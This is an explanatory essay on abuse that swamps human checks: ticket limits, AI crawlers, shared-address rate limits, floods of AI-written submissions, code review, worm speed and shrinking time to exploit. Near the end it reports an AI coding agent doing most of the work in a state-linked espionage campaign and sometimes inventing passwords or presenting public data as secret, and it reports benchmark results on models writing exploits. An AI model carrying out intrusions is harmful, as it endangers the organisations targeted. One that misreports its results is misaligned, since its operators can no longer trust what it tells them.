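A purchase limit is a rate limit that counts goods. If a concert promoter allows six tickets per customer, the ticket seller needs to tell customers apart. According to the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the largest US ticket seller, Ticketmaster, checks whether purchases come from verifiable accounts with their own credit cards and network addresses. It sometimes also sends a code to the buyer's phone.

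These limits are under great pressure when tickets sell for well below what people would pay. During the 2022 sale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour, billions of requests from fans, bots and resellers overwhelmed Ticketmaster's website, and the company cancelled the planned sale to the general public (Claims Journal, *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller for Evading Taylor Swift’s Eras Tour Ticket Limits*, 2025).

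Congress had already made it illegal, in the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, to circumvent the technical measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits. In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, under the Act. This was only the second time the Act had been enforced, according to Relix's *FTC Files BOTS Act Suit Against Key Investment Group* (2025).

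The FTC alleges that the broker bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. The broker allegedly bought so many by multiplying everything Ticketmaster counted, including accounts, card numbers, network addresses and phone numbers.

For one Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, the broker allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273. Those accounts could have bought 294 tickets at six each, so every account may have stayed within the limit. For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, the broker allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets. Those accounts could have bought only 1,108 within the limit, so some of them must also have exceeded it.

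The Swift tickets brought in $119,227, or about $2,400 per account. The broker paid about $150 per ticket on average across all its purchases. If the Swift tickets cost the same, and they may have cost more, the broker made a profit of roughly $1,600 per account from one evening. That much profit justifies a lot of effort on each account, and a phone code or a separate credit card is a small expense.

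Key Investment Group (2025) says in its own suit against the FTC that it doesn't use bots, and it has argued that the Act therefore doesn't apply. The US District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that reading in April in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). The Act covers "any person", and the court noted that the same harm could come from "individuals who work in concert to recreate what bots otherwise accomplish".

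If the broker is right about the facts, this case shows that a purchase limit can fail without bots. Software makes it easier to run thousands of accounts, but the limit already depended on each customer having only one.

The allegations remain unproven. The US District Court for the District of Maryland had to assume they were true when it refused to dismiss the case. The broker also says that Ticketmaster encouraged its purchases, a question the court left for a later stage. If so, the limit failed partly because the company in charge of it didn't try very hard to enforce it. The FTC has brought a separate BOTS Act suit against Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, and the company is seeking to have that suit dismissed, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company’s bid* (2026). *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge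 To FTC Case* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the judge threw out the broker's own suit in June, so the broker will have to make its constitutional arguments in the FTC's case against it.

### Crawlers

People who use stolen passwords or buy up scarce tickets break rules for money. Operators of public websites have a different problem, because they want people to read their pages and can't easily object to any one request. But they rely on readers being slow. A person reads a few pages on a popular subject, while a *crawler*, a program that collects web pages in bulk, may work through the whole site.

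*How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) reports that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from Wikimedia had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of programs collecting material for AI models. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic.

The difference comes from how Wikimedia stores its pages. When several people in a region read the same article, a nearby data centre keeps a copy and can serve it using few resources. Crawlers also request articles that hardly anyone reads, and those requests have to go to a core data centre, which uses more resources. If both percentages count requests in the same way, a bot's request was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be one of these heavier requests. A limit that counts all requests equally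 therefore understates the load from crawlers, which is a good reason for Wikimedia's plan to count server time.

Crawlers also use up the spare capacity a site keeps for emergencies. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could manage. But many visitors also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, a few of Wikimedia's connections filled up, and pages loaded slowly for some people for about an hour. Mueller and colleagues say the site should have handled the surge easily, but the constant load from bots had left it with less spare capacity.

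A commenter on the article, who works on the community newspaper that republished it, thought the Wikimedia Foundation was partly to blame. Wikimedia offers its text as bulk downloads, but it hadn't offered one for its media files in over a decade, so anyone who wanted all the images had to crawl for them. This is a fair point about the images, but Mueller replied that crawlers also take material that Wikimedia does offer in bulk.

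Ordinary rate limits might have been enough for Wikimedia if each crawler had used one address. heise online's *OpenStreetMap is concerned* describes how requests came to be spread across many addresses at OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain. Its developer Grant Slater used to see one or a few addresses making more than 10,000 requests each. More recently, he saw 100,000 addresses in a single week, each making only a few requests. No rate limit can stop this, because a limit low enough to block those addresses would also block ordinary map users.

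Other sites have had similar problems. In April 2025, the wiki of OpenWrt, which makes software for internet routers, came under heavy load from a huge number of home internet addresses, mostly in Brazil. Baptiste, in *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, called the traffic "extremely difficult to rate-limit or block". He inferred that AI companies were responsible, but proxies make it hard to tell who is behind a request.

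They also make it hard to tell how many requests come from bots. Wikipedia recorded an apparent rise in human readers in May and June 2025. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, the foundation improved its detection and concluded that much of the increase came from bots designed to look human. The 35% figure for bots' share of page views was probably too low.

### Too tight or too loose

Defenders could lower the cap on each address, but many people share one. IPv4, the older and still widespread form of internet address, allows only 4.3 billion addresses, so internet providers often put many customers behind the same one. Giotsas and Fayed note in the Cloudflare study *One IP address, many users* that a single address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of people, who usually don't know they are sharing it.

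Suppose a mobile operator has 2,000 customers behind one address, and 5% of them log in to a site in the same hour. If the site allows ten attempts per address per hour, it turns away 90 of those 100 people. If it raises the cap to 200 to leave some margin, somebody with 5,000 addresses can try a million passwords in an hour, which would have taken 100,000 addresses under the old cap. As long as the site counts attempts by address, it can't turn away fewer customers without allowing attackers more guesses.

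Giotsas and Fayed found that rate limits harm people who share IP addresses. Websites using Cloudflare applied the limits to shared addresses three times as often as to others, even though the median proportion of traffic from bots was about the same (4.8% for shared addresses and 4.7% for the rest) and the average was lower for shared addresses (7% against 13.1%). This mostly harms people in poorer countries, because organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago. Sharing is especially common in Africa.

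Counting requests by something other than address also has problems. Wikimedia's limit for well-behaved bots counted requests by the contact details each bot sends with them. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *rest gateway*, many bots send the details of whoever wrote the software, so unrelated users share one allowance. A dishonest operator can also change the details to escape the limit. In April 2026 an engineer proposed counting by address instead. A colleague objected that a bot run by a large cloud company such as Oracle would then get "1000x the limits you grant to a researcher", and they dropped the idea.

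The engineers settled on a list of exceptions for networks where many users share one address. Somebody has to maintain this list by hand, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *api rate limiting* (2025). Such lists never cover everyone. When Wikimedia's task tracker slowed down a contributor on an employer's network, a staff member explained on Phabricator that they couldn't distinguish this traffic from scraping, and advised the contributor to "use a home IP or do things slower".

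The limits also restrict compliant operators the most. In April 2025, Wikimedia's policy asked crawlers to download media at no more than 25 megabits a second. The media collection held 144 million files. Even if the files averaged only one megabyte, a crawler that followed the policy would need about a year and a half to copy them all. One that spread its requests over thousands of addresses could finish in days.

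### Where limits still hold

A limit on attempts per account or device holds when an attacker can't get more attempts by using more accounts or devices. For example, Apple's *Passcodes and passwords* explains that an iPhone combines the passcode with an identifier unique to the device, so every guess has to run on that phone and an attacker gains nothing by using 100,000 others.

Each guess takes about 80 milliseconds to check. At that speed, trying all million six-digit passcodes would take less than a day, so the phone also makes the user wait after repeated mistakes. The wait is one minute after the fourth wrong guess and rises to eight hours after the ninth. After the tenth, the phone locks and its owner must connect it to a computer. Ten guesses take more than 12 hours and have a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a random six-digit code, though the chance is higher if the owner used a birthday.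 A separate part of the chip, the Secure Enclave, enforces the waits, and restarting the phone doesn't shorten them.

A website can't simply copy this. If ten wrong guesses locked an online account, anyone could lock another user out by entering ten wrong passwords. An iPhone mostly avoids this problem because a person has to be holding it to guess. On the Mac, Apple lifts the limits once the owner has logged in, so that malicious software can't use up the guesses and destroy the owner's data.

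Websites can still make identities scarce. If a stolen login is worth $1 and one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an identity capped at ten attempts an hour earns the attacker one cent an hour. A rented address that costs a tenth of a cent an hour is very profitable at that rate. Under the same cap, an account that costs $5 to open would have to go unnoticed for 500 hours, or about three weeks, to pay for itself.

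Tweed (2026), in *New global API rate limits*, announced that Wikimedia would set low limits for anonymous requests to the interfaces that programs use, and higher limits for users who identify themselves. About a third of requests to these interfaces had come from unidentified sources. Ordinary accounts are still easy to create, so the higher limits may also be abused. Bots approved by a Wikimedia community are exempt from the new limits. Approval is hard to obtain in bulk because volunteers have to consider the applications, which works as long as there aren't too many to read.

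## What happened when machines filled queues that people had to read?

Most organisations whose queues filled up coped by having people read a smaller share of what arrived. Some ignored most of it or closed the queue, and others let software do part of the judging.

Every item in a review queue takes up a person's time, even if that person rejects it. A website, by contrast, checks CAPTCHA answers by machine, so rejecting a million wrong ones costs it almost nothing. Suppose a program writes a short story for one cent, and an editor who earns $20 an hour needs three minutes to reject it. The editor's time costs $1, a hundred times as much as the story. Correctly rejecting a thousand such stories takes the editor 50 hours, and honest writers have to wait in the meantime.

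The effort of writing also used to filter submissions. Someone who had spent three weeks on a story had probably read the magazine's guidelines, and someone who described a software flaw in detail had probably looked at the code. Readers can no longer infer either from a polished text. *More Versus Better* (2026), by the editors of the management journal *Organization Science*, reports that the journal rejects most of the low-quality, AI-assisted papers it receives, many at the first screening, but that they still place a substantial burden on volunteer editors and reviewers.

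### Comments on net neutrality

The problem is older than AI models that write well. In 2017 the US telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It invited the public to comment, as US agencies normally must. *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (Hitlin, Olmstead and Toor, 2017) counted 21.7 million electronic comments in four months, compared with nearly four million submissions in 2014. Only 6% were unique. At a minute each, reading all 21.7 million would have taken 180 people about a year.

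The Office of the New York Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reports in *New York Attorney General*. An industry group called Broadband for America had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of them, or about 49 cents each. The firms doing the work were supposed to find people who agreed to send a comment, but one firm copied the details of about 1.4 million people from a stolen database, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign*. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules.

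Simple templates were enough to do this. On 19 July, 475,482 comments arrived in a single second, nearly all of them variations on one advocacy site's letter. The timing is better evidence of automation than of fraud, because a group uploading letters that real people had signed could produce the same pattern. The FCC had a procedure for confirming email addresses, but Hitlin and colleagues could confirm that it was used for only 3% of comments.

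The FCC avoided having to read all the comments by not treating them as votes. In letters to senators (FCC, 2018), chairman Ajit Pai wrote that the agency didn't decide by tallying comments, didn't verify commenters' identities, and hadn't relied on comments that merely stated support or opposition. An official had already told reporters that form letters without new facts or serious legal arguments had little bearing on the decision, according to the Benton Institute's *FCC ignored your net neutrality comment*. The FCC voted to repeal the net neutrality rules in December 2017.

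If Pai's account is right, the fake comments made no difference to the outcome, but neither did the form letters that people had honestly signed. There were probably around three million of these letters, if the Attorney General's figures are right. The docket also became a poor guide to public opinion. *Tide of Comments to FCC Favored Net Neutrality, Analysis Finds* (Cavanagh, 2018) reports that Stanford University researchers examined only the 800,000 or so unique comments, which favoured net neutrality. To do this, they had to set aside about 96% of the record.

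Picking out the unique comments depended on the fake ones being repetitive. In one batch of 86,237 comments, no two were exactly alike, but all of them followed an obvious pattern. A current language model could give each fake comment its own argument, and the method would then achieve very little.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

Software is good at recognising copies, and Facebook relied on this in March 2019, after a terrorist livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, on the platform. According to *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019), the broadcast lasted 17 minutes and had fewer than 200 views, and no user reported it until 12 minutes after it ended. Facebook prioritised reports about live videos, and reports of suicide in videos that had recently been live. This report fit neither category, so Facebook handled it under different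 procedures. The video had about 4,000 views before Facebook removed it.

By then people had copied it. Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, or 17 every second. It had about 15,000 content reviewers at the time. If each copy took a minute to check, the work would have kept about a thousand reviewers busy around the clock. Facebook could have spared that many, but they would first have had to find the copies among everything else users uploaded. Each copy would have stayed online until a reviewer reached it.

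So people judged the video once, and software applied their judgment to the copies. Facebook's *Update on New Zealand* (2019) explains that the company made a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the original and automatically removed videos that looked similar. Its systems blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, before other users could see them.

About 300,000 copies got past this check. Some people had edited the video to avoid detection, while others had filmed a screen with their phones. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions and also started matching soundtracks. Blocking 80% at upload is a good result for the first day, though the figure excludes any copies Facebook never found.

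Rosen also explains why Facebook decided against a broadcast delay like the ones some television stations use. There were millions of live broadcasts a day, too many for a delay to help, and a delay would also have made viewers' reports arrive later. The first objection is convincing, because a delay is useful only if a person or program examines the item while it waits.

### Clarkesworld's submissions

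Generated stories are harder to screen than copied videos because there is no original to match them against. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which accepts stories from anyone, typically received 1,100 a month, according to Quartz. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The magazine's editor, Neil Clarke, said in WDIY's *Sci-Fi magazine stops submissions after flood of AI generated stories* (2023) that by noon on 20 February 2023 it had received 700 legitimate stories and 500 machine-written ones that month. The legitimate stories were arriving at about the usual rate, so machine-written stories accounted for nearly all the increase. More than 50 submissions had come in that morning, and Clarke closed the queue.

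Few of the stories had fooled Clarke. Clarke (2023) wrote in *A Concerning Trend* that rejecting them and banning their senders had been simple, but that the number of stories was growing too fast and detection would only get harder. Websites and online channels were promoting writing as an easy way to make money, and focused on magazines that paid well and always took submissions.

Hardly any of these senders can have earned anything from Clarkesworld, yet submissions kept coming. The rule that abuse stops when it no longer pays assumes that people know their chances. Someone who loses three weeks' work to a rejection may think hard before trying again, but someone who loses only a minute can send another story the same day. Newcomers who haven't yet been rejected also keep arriving.

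The magazine reopened in March 2023 with an automated check that Clarke programmed himself. It sends suspicious stories to a separate queue that only he reads, so the magazine's other first readers can concentrate on the rest. Clarke (2026) reports in *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* that the magazine received 14,805 submissions in 2025, not counting the AI-generated ones that led to bans. That was about 130 a month more than in 2024. The number of stories he suspected of being partly AI-written, but couldn't be sure about, rose by about the same amount, so the number he trusted barely changed.

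In a May 2025 post, Clarke says the new process has withstood surges significantly worse than the one that closed the magazine, but has also added substantially to his own work. He calls the check a "pressure valve" and says its purpose isn't to save time.

### Bug reports at curl

An experienced editor can often reject a bad story after a page. A false report of a security flaw can take much longer to dismiss, because somebody has to check whether the software behaves as described. Dismissing a real flaw also does more harm than overlooking a good story, because it leaves the software's users exposed.

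curl, a free and very widely used program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay a reward, or *bug bounty*, to people who reported security flaws. It ended the payments at the end of January 2026. According to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, the vast majority of the AI-generated reports it received were nonsense, and working this out cost the maintainers a lot of time. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that they had to slow the flood "in order not to drown".

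Even a few false reports can take up much of a small team's time. If three maintainers each spend an hour on a false report before they agree to close it, ten such reports a week take 30 hours. The sender may need a few minutes for each, and has good reason to keep going while there is a reward. If one report in a thousand earned $1,000, each would be worth a dollar on average, far more than it costs to generate.

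Ending the bounty removes that incentive, but not the wish to get credit for finding a flaw. It also ends payment for careful work, including by people who use AI well. According to a passage Tsai quotes in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

curl had moved its security reports to the code-hosting site GitHub at the same time, and soon regretted it. From 1 March it went back to taking them through HackerOne, a platform for handling such reports, still without rewards, as curl (2026) announced in *curl security moves again*.

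Better AI models will probably produce fewer nonsensical reports, but they won't necessarily shorten the queue. A correct report takes more work than a false one because somebody has to fix the flaw after confirming it. A project that received reports of as many real vulnerabilities as Mozilla found in Firefox would have a long queue even if every report was excellent.

### Code review at one company

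Software companies are now getting extra submissions that they want. Programmers usually propose each change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured as the number of pull requests merged, or accepted into the code, per engineer each month.

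The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The study reports the changes in reviewing as percentages of all pull requests, but counts are easier to interpret because the total tripled. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before the increase, it later handled 310. The table shows roughly what happened to each group.

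| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19 | 260 |

People did more reviews in total than before. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. Such an approval isn't always careless, since some changes need no comment, but it leaves no evidence that anyone read the code closely. People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time could easily fall into the same habit.

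Close review also didn't get faster. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written comment from a person took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company shortened its overall delays by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

All this had no visible effect on the share of pull requests that developers later *reverted*, or undid, which fell slightly across the company. Authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-written change. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right, because if a third of the changes had skipped human review and many of those had been badly broken, somebody would have had to undo them.

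A flat share of reverts is much weaker evidence that the reviewing was as good as before. The share could stay flat because the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, because AI-written code had fewer obvious faults, or because human reviewers had never prevented many reverts. It could also stay flat because nobody had noticed the new faults yet. Developers usually revert a change because something has visibly gone wrong, so they tend to leave in code that works but is hard to maintain or contains an undiscovered security hole.

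In the study's model, bug fixes per developer also rose faster than pull requests overall, by 2.6 times compared with 1.8. The study doesn't show whether the added fixes came from the company using AI to clean up old faults in its code or from repairing new ones that AI had just introduced.

Code review is also meant to teach a second person how the code works, which reverts don't measure. When an AI tool wrote most of a change and no person reads it, there may be nobody who understands it well.

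Human review also seems to be less common where automation is heaviest, although the link with AI-written code itself is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat the code. For people the study classes as "fleet operators" of AI agents, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

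Reviewers are also using AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers studied used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, and between 13% and 23% had it generate review comments autonomously. The study's interviews suggest that growing volume may be leading people to adopt these tools.

### Closing, charging, vetting and sorting

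Closing the queue is the quickest response, but it shuts out every honest submitter. While Clarkesworld was closed, it turned away roughly 36 legitimate stories a day. An agency that must take public comments before it changes a rule can't close its queue.

A milder version is to cap the number of submissions. The magazine Strange Horizons planned three submission periods for 2025, with limits of 1,000, 300 and 500 stories, and said it would close its portal whenever it reached the limit. A cap guarantees that the editors can finish reading, but it favors whoever submits first, and a program can submit within seconds of the opening. If half of the first 1,000 stories were machine-written, honest writers would get only 500 places, and those who missed out would tend to be people who were at work or asleep when the portal opened.

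A submission fee would replace some of the deterrent that the effort of writing used to provide. Clarke thought it would exclude too many legitimate authors, according to Axios' *Science fiction mag swamped by AI-penned stories* (2023), and Clarkesworld's 2025 figures support his concern. About 1.2% of submissions reached the second round that year, so at $3 a story, writers would pay an average of about $250 for each story that got that far.

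Fees also favor people with more money. If the FCC had charged $1 a comment, the Californian teenager would have needed $7.7 million. Broadband for America's campaign would have cost $12.7 million instead of $4.2 million, but an industry might well pay that much to influence a major regulation. Many ordinary citizens would have chosen not to comment rather than pay $1.

Judging people by reputation favors those who already have one. Clarkesworld has banned thousands of people for submitting generated work, and curl threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time. Bans, like rate limits, work poorly when a new account is free. A magazine could accept stories only from authors it knows, but Clarke worried that such steps would shut out new and international writers, whom short fiction needs.

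Checking names wouldn't have helped the FCC much, because many of the fake comments used real people's names. A confirmation email to each person's own address would have been more useful.

Automated sorting keeps the queue open to everyone, so how much it harms honest people depends on its mistakes. Suppose a detector flags 95% of machine-written stories and 5% of human ones. Of the 1,200 stories that Clarkesworld received in February 2023, it would have flagged 475 of the 500 machine-written ones and 35 of the 700 by honest writers. In a quieter month with 700 human stories and only 50 machine-written ones, it would still flag 35 honest writers, more than 40% of everyone flagged. A magazine that banned everyone flagged would soon have banned hundreds of honest writers.

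Clarke's process makes such mistakes much less serious. He reads every flagged story himself and bans people only when he is certain. If he is 99% sure, he rejects the story and marks the author for closer attention. He returns wrongly flagged stories to the main queue, delayed by between a few hours and a couple of weeks, and the magazine has published some of them. Facebook could safely let software act alone because the software was looking for copies of one known video. But for unfamiliar videos, Facebook worried that a system that flagged thousands of harmless video-game streams would bury the few videos that reviewers urgently needed to see.

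Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* argues that institutions may have to accept AI assistance with this work, even though defensive AI will never win outright. Clarkesworld's experience supports both points. Clarke has had to change his check regularly as the patterns shifted. Senders have moved from fully generated stories to partly generated ones, which are harder to identify.

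His process also still depends on how much one person can read. At three minutes each, 500 suspicious stories a month take him 25 hours. Ten times as many would take 250 hours, more than a full-time job. He would then have to find other readers or let the software reject stories by itself, and he has written that he would never trust an algorithm to make the final assessment.

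## When did attacks become faster than human response?

Self-spreading programs became faster than any human response in January 2003, when one reached most of its targets within ten minutes. Attacks on newly found software flaws sped up more gradually. They used to start weeks after the fix came out, but by 2026 some started before it.

### Worms

A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next through a flaw in their software. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red infected more than 359,000 computers in a day. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted its spread with a formula from the study of epidemics:

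da/dt = K a (1 − a)

Here a is the share of vulnerable machines the worm has infected, and K is the number of others each infected machine infects per hour at the start. The worm grows exponentially while a is small, then slows as it runs out of new machines to infect. The time from 1% to 90% infected depends only on K, so a worm with ten times the K takes a tenth of the time.

Code Red's K was about 1.8, and the researchers argued that a worm's K could be far higher. They forecast a "Warhol worm", named after the artist's remark about fifteen minutes of fame, that would infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour, and a "flash worm" that would do so in tens of seconds, "so fast that no human-mediated counter-response is possible". Weaver had proposed the Warhol worm soon after Code Red, and told Science News that it "could cause maximum damage before people could respond".

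The Slammer worm proved them right within a year. It started spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. At first, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to their earlier report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer was faster because it didn't have to wait for a reply from each computer it contacted, as Code Red did, so its speed was limited mainly by the capacity of its victims' internet connections.

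Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes just over 16 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. The real worm took somewhat longer because it clogged the networks it was spreading through. If somebody had noticed it at 750 machines, or 1% of the total, by the formula it would have reached half of all vulnerable machines 56 seconds later. In that time, they would have had to work out what was happening, decide what to block, and persuade thousands of organisations to block it. Noticing it at 375 machines would have gained them another 8.5 seconds.

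People responded to Slammer quickly by human standards, and many sites were filtering out its traffic within an hour. That would have been soon enough to slow Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes and so needed about 11 hours to reach 359,000 machines. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, because its traffic was distinctive and little else of importance used the same channel. But Moore and colleagues found that even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so the filters relieved the networks without limiting the infection.

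Slammer had no code meant to do damage, but the congestion it caused still led to cancelled flights and cash machine failures. Moore and colleagues point out that a stealthier worm could have gone dormant after ten minutes, and people might then have needed hours or days to identify the attack. They concluded that defences against worms had to be automatic.

Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw in July 2002, six months before the worm appeared, and a computer with the fix was immune however fast the worm spread. The owners of those 75,000 machines had not installed it by then, which left them only ten minutes to respond, too little time to stop the worm.

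### The race to install a fix

A software fix, or *patch*, can help attackers find the flaw it repairs. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one to see which part the developers thought was dangerous. Turning that knowledge into a working attack, or *exploit*, takes skill and time, and that delay used to protect people who hadn't installed the patch yet.

The usual rules for disclosing software flaws depend on attackers being slow. Researchers who find a flaw generally tell the developer privately and wait before publishing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives developers 90 days to release a patch. If they do, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details. The 90-day wait assumes that no attacker will find the same flaw in that time, and the 30-day wait assumes that most attackers can't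 work out the details from the patch that quickly.

To check the second assumption, researchers measure the *time to exploit*, usually the time from a patch's release to the first known attack. It varies widely from case to case. Slammer appeared six months after its patch, while the first version of Code Red appeared 25 days after a security company published the flaw it used.

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, measures the average time from a patch's release to attackers' first use of the flaw. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) gives averages of 63 days for 2018–2019, 44 days for 2020 to early 2021, 32 days for 2021–2022 and five days for 2023. These cover only flaws that attackers are known to have used, including some used before a patch existed. Mandiant also removed 15 outliers from the 2023 data. With them included, the average is 47 days, so the drop from 32 days to five depends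 heavily on how one treats a few extreme cases. The averages will also tend to be too short, because flaws that attackers first use several years later aren't in the data yet.

Mandiant's counts are easier to trust than its averages. It counted 41 flaws from 2023 that attackers first exploited after a patch came out. Attackers exploited 12 of them within a week of the patch and more than half within a month. A 30-day wait before publishing details evidently doesn't hold back attackers who move that quickly.

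Code Red gives a rough idea of what this means for users. When it reappeared on 1 August 2001, its spread rate, K, had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in 11 days. The ratio of the two values suggests about 60%. At a steady pace, that means fixing half of the remaining machines every eight days. Less than 1% of machines would then still be vulnerable if attackers took 63 days to produce an exploit, 6% if they took 32 days, 65% if they took five days, and 92% if they took one day.

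Real patching is less regular than this. People probably hurried in July 2001 because Code Red was in the news, and some machines go unpatched for years. But the calculation shows why attackers can gain so much from a shorter time to exploit even if defenders are no slower than before.

### What AI has changed

AI can help an attacker find unknown flaws, turn a known flaw into an exploit, or attack more targets at once. Progress in one of these abilities doesn't imply the same progress in the others.

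People now find software vulnerabilities faster. Mozilla, for example, found 271 in Firefox. Faster discovery doesn't by itself favour attackers, since developers can search their own code and fix what they find before anyone else knows about it.

Faster exploitation is more worrying, because it shortens the time users have to install a patch. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back from general release partly because of this ability. One benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 since-fixed flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model received the vulnerable version and the patch, which is roughly what an attacker has on the day a fix comes out. Over several attempts, Mythos Preview produced a full exploit for 21 of the flaws. No other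 model produced a full exploit in the same set-up, though one produced two with the help of proprietary software built around it.

ExploitBench limits the number of steps a model can take but not the time. A second benchmark, ExploitGym, gives a model two hours for each of 898 flaws that developers have already fixed, along with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, or about 17%, while Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, succeeded on 15. Running all 898 attempts at the same time would have produced 157 exploits within two hours, so the gain is in how many exploits can be produced at once as well as how quickly each one is produced.

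The tests were easier than real attacks in some ways. ExploitGym's main results come from runs with some standard protections switched off, and nobody was defending the target in either benchmark. Anthropic ran the tests of its own models, but outside researchers led both benchmarks, and ExploitBench's makers verified the results on that benchmark. Even so, the increase from 15 to 157 is too large to attribute to the set-up, which was the same for both models. Cheng and colleagues expected models as capable as Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months (between November 2026 and May 2027).

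The best-known evidence on scale comes from a real espionage campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation. At its busiest, the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and investigated it for ten days, while closing accounts and warning the targets.

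With a few people, the group ran many intrusions that would each normally have needed an operator's attention. It mostly used ordinary hacking tools rather than new flaws discovered by AI. In the terms of *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, a kind of attack whose cost used to rise with every target had become more scalable.

But the group got into only a small number of the organisations. The agent sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret, and its operators had to check its results, which slowed them down. Anthropic also published few technical details, so outsiders can't easily verify the 80–90% figure.

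### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 attackers and defenders raced over two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October.

According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer noticed the first signs of one PHP flaw in 2024. Nobody found a practical way to exploit it, the security team couldn't agree on how to fix it, and the work stalled and restarted for months. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security company that was using AI in its work, reported a way to take over a server through the same flaw. For this flaw, the advance in 2026 was more in finding a way to exploit it than in discovering it.

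OpenAI reported the same underlying fault to PHP on the same day, and another security company, Wiz, reported a further way to attack it 13 days later. This weakens the assumption behind the 90-day period. The PHP developers took 71 days from the first report to the release, well within the usual limit, but at least three groups knew of the fault within the first two weeks. The groups weren't entirely independent, because Calif was working under an OpenAI programme and may have used similar models. But attackers can also use similar models, which might lead them to the same fault.

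The developers had planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but the flaws' official identifiers began to circulate online on 20 October, and the project released the fixes the next day. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that somebody had already tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, against a decoy server that the company runs to attract attacks.

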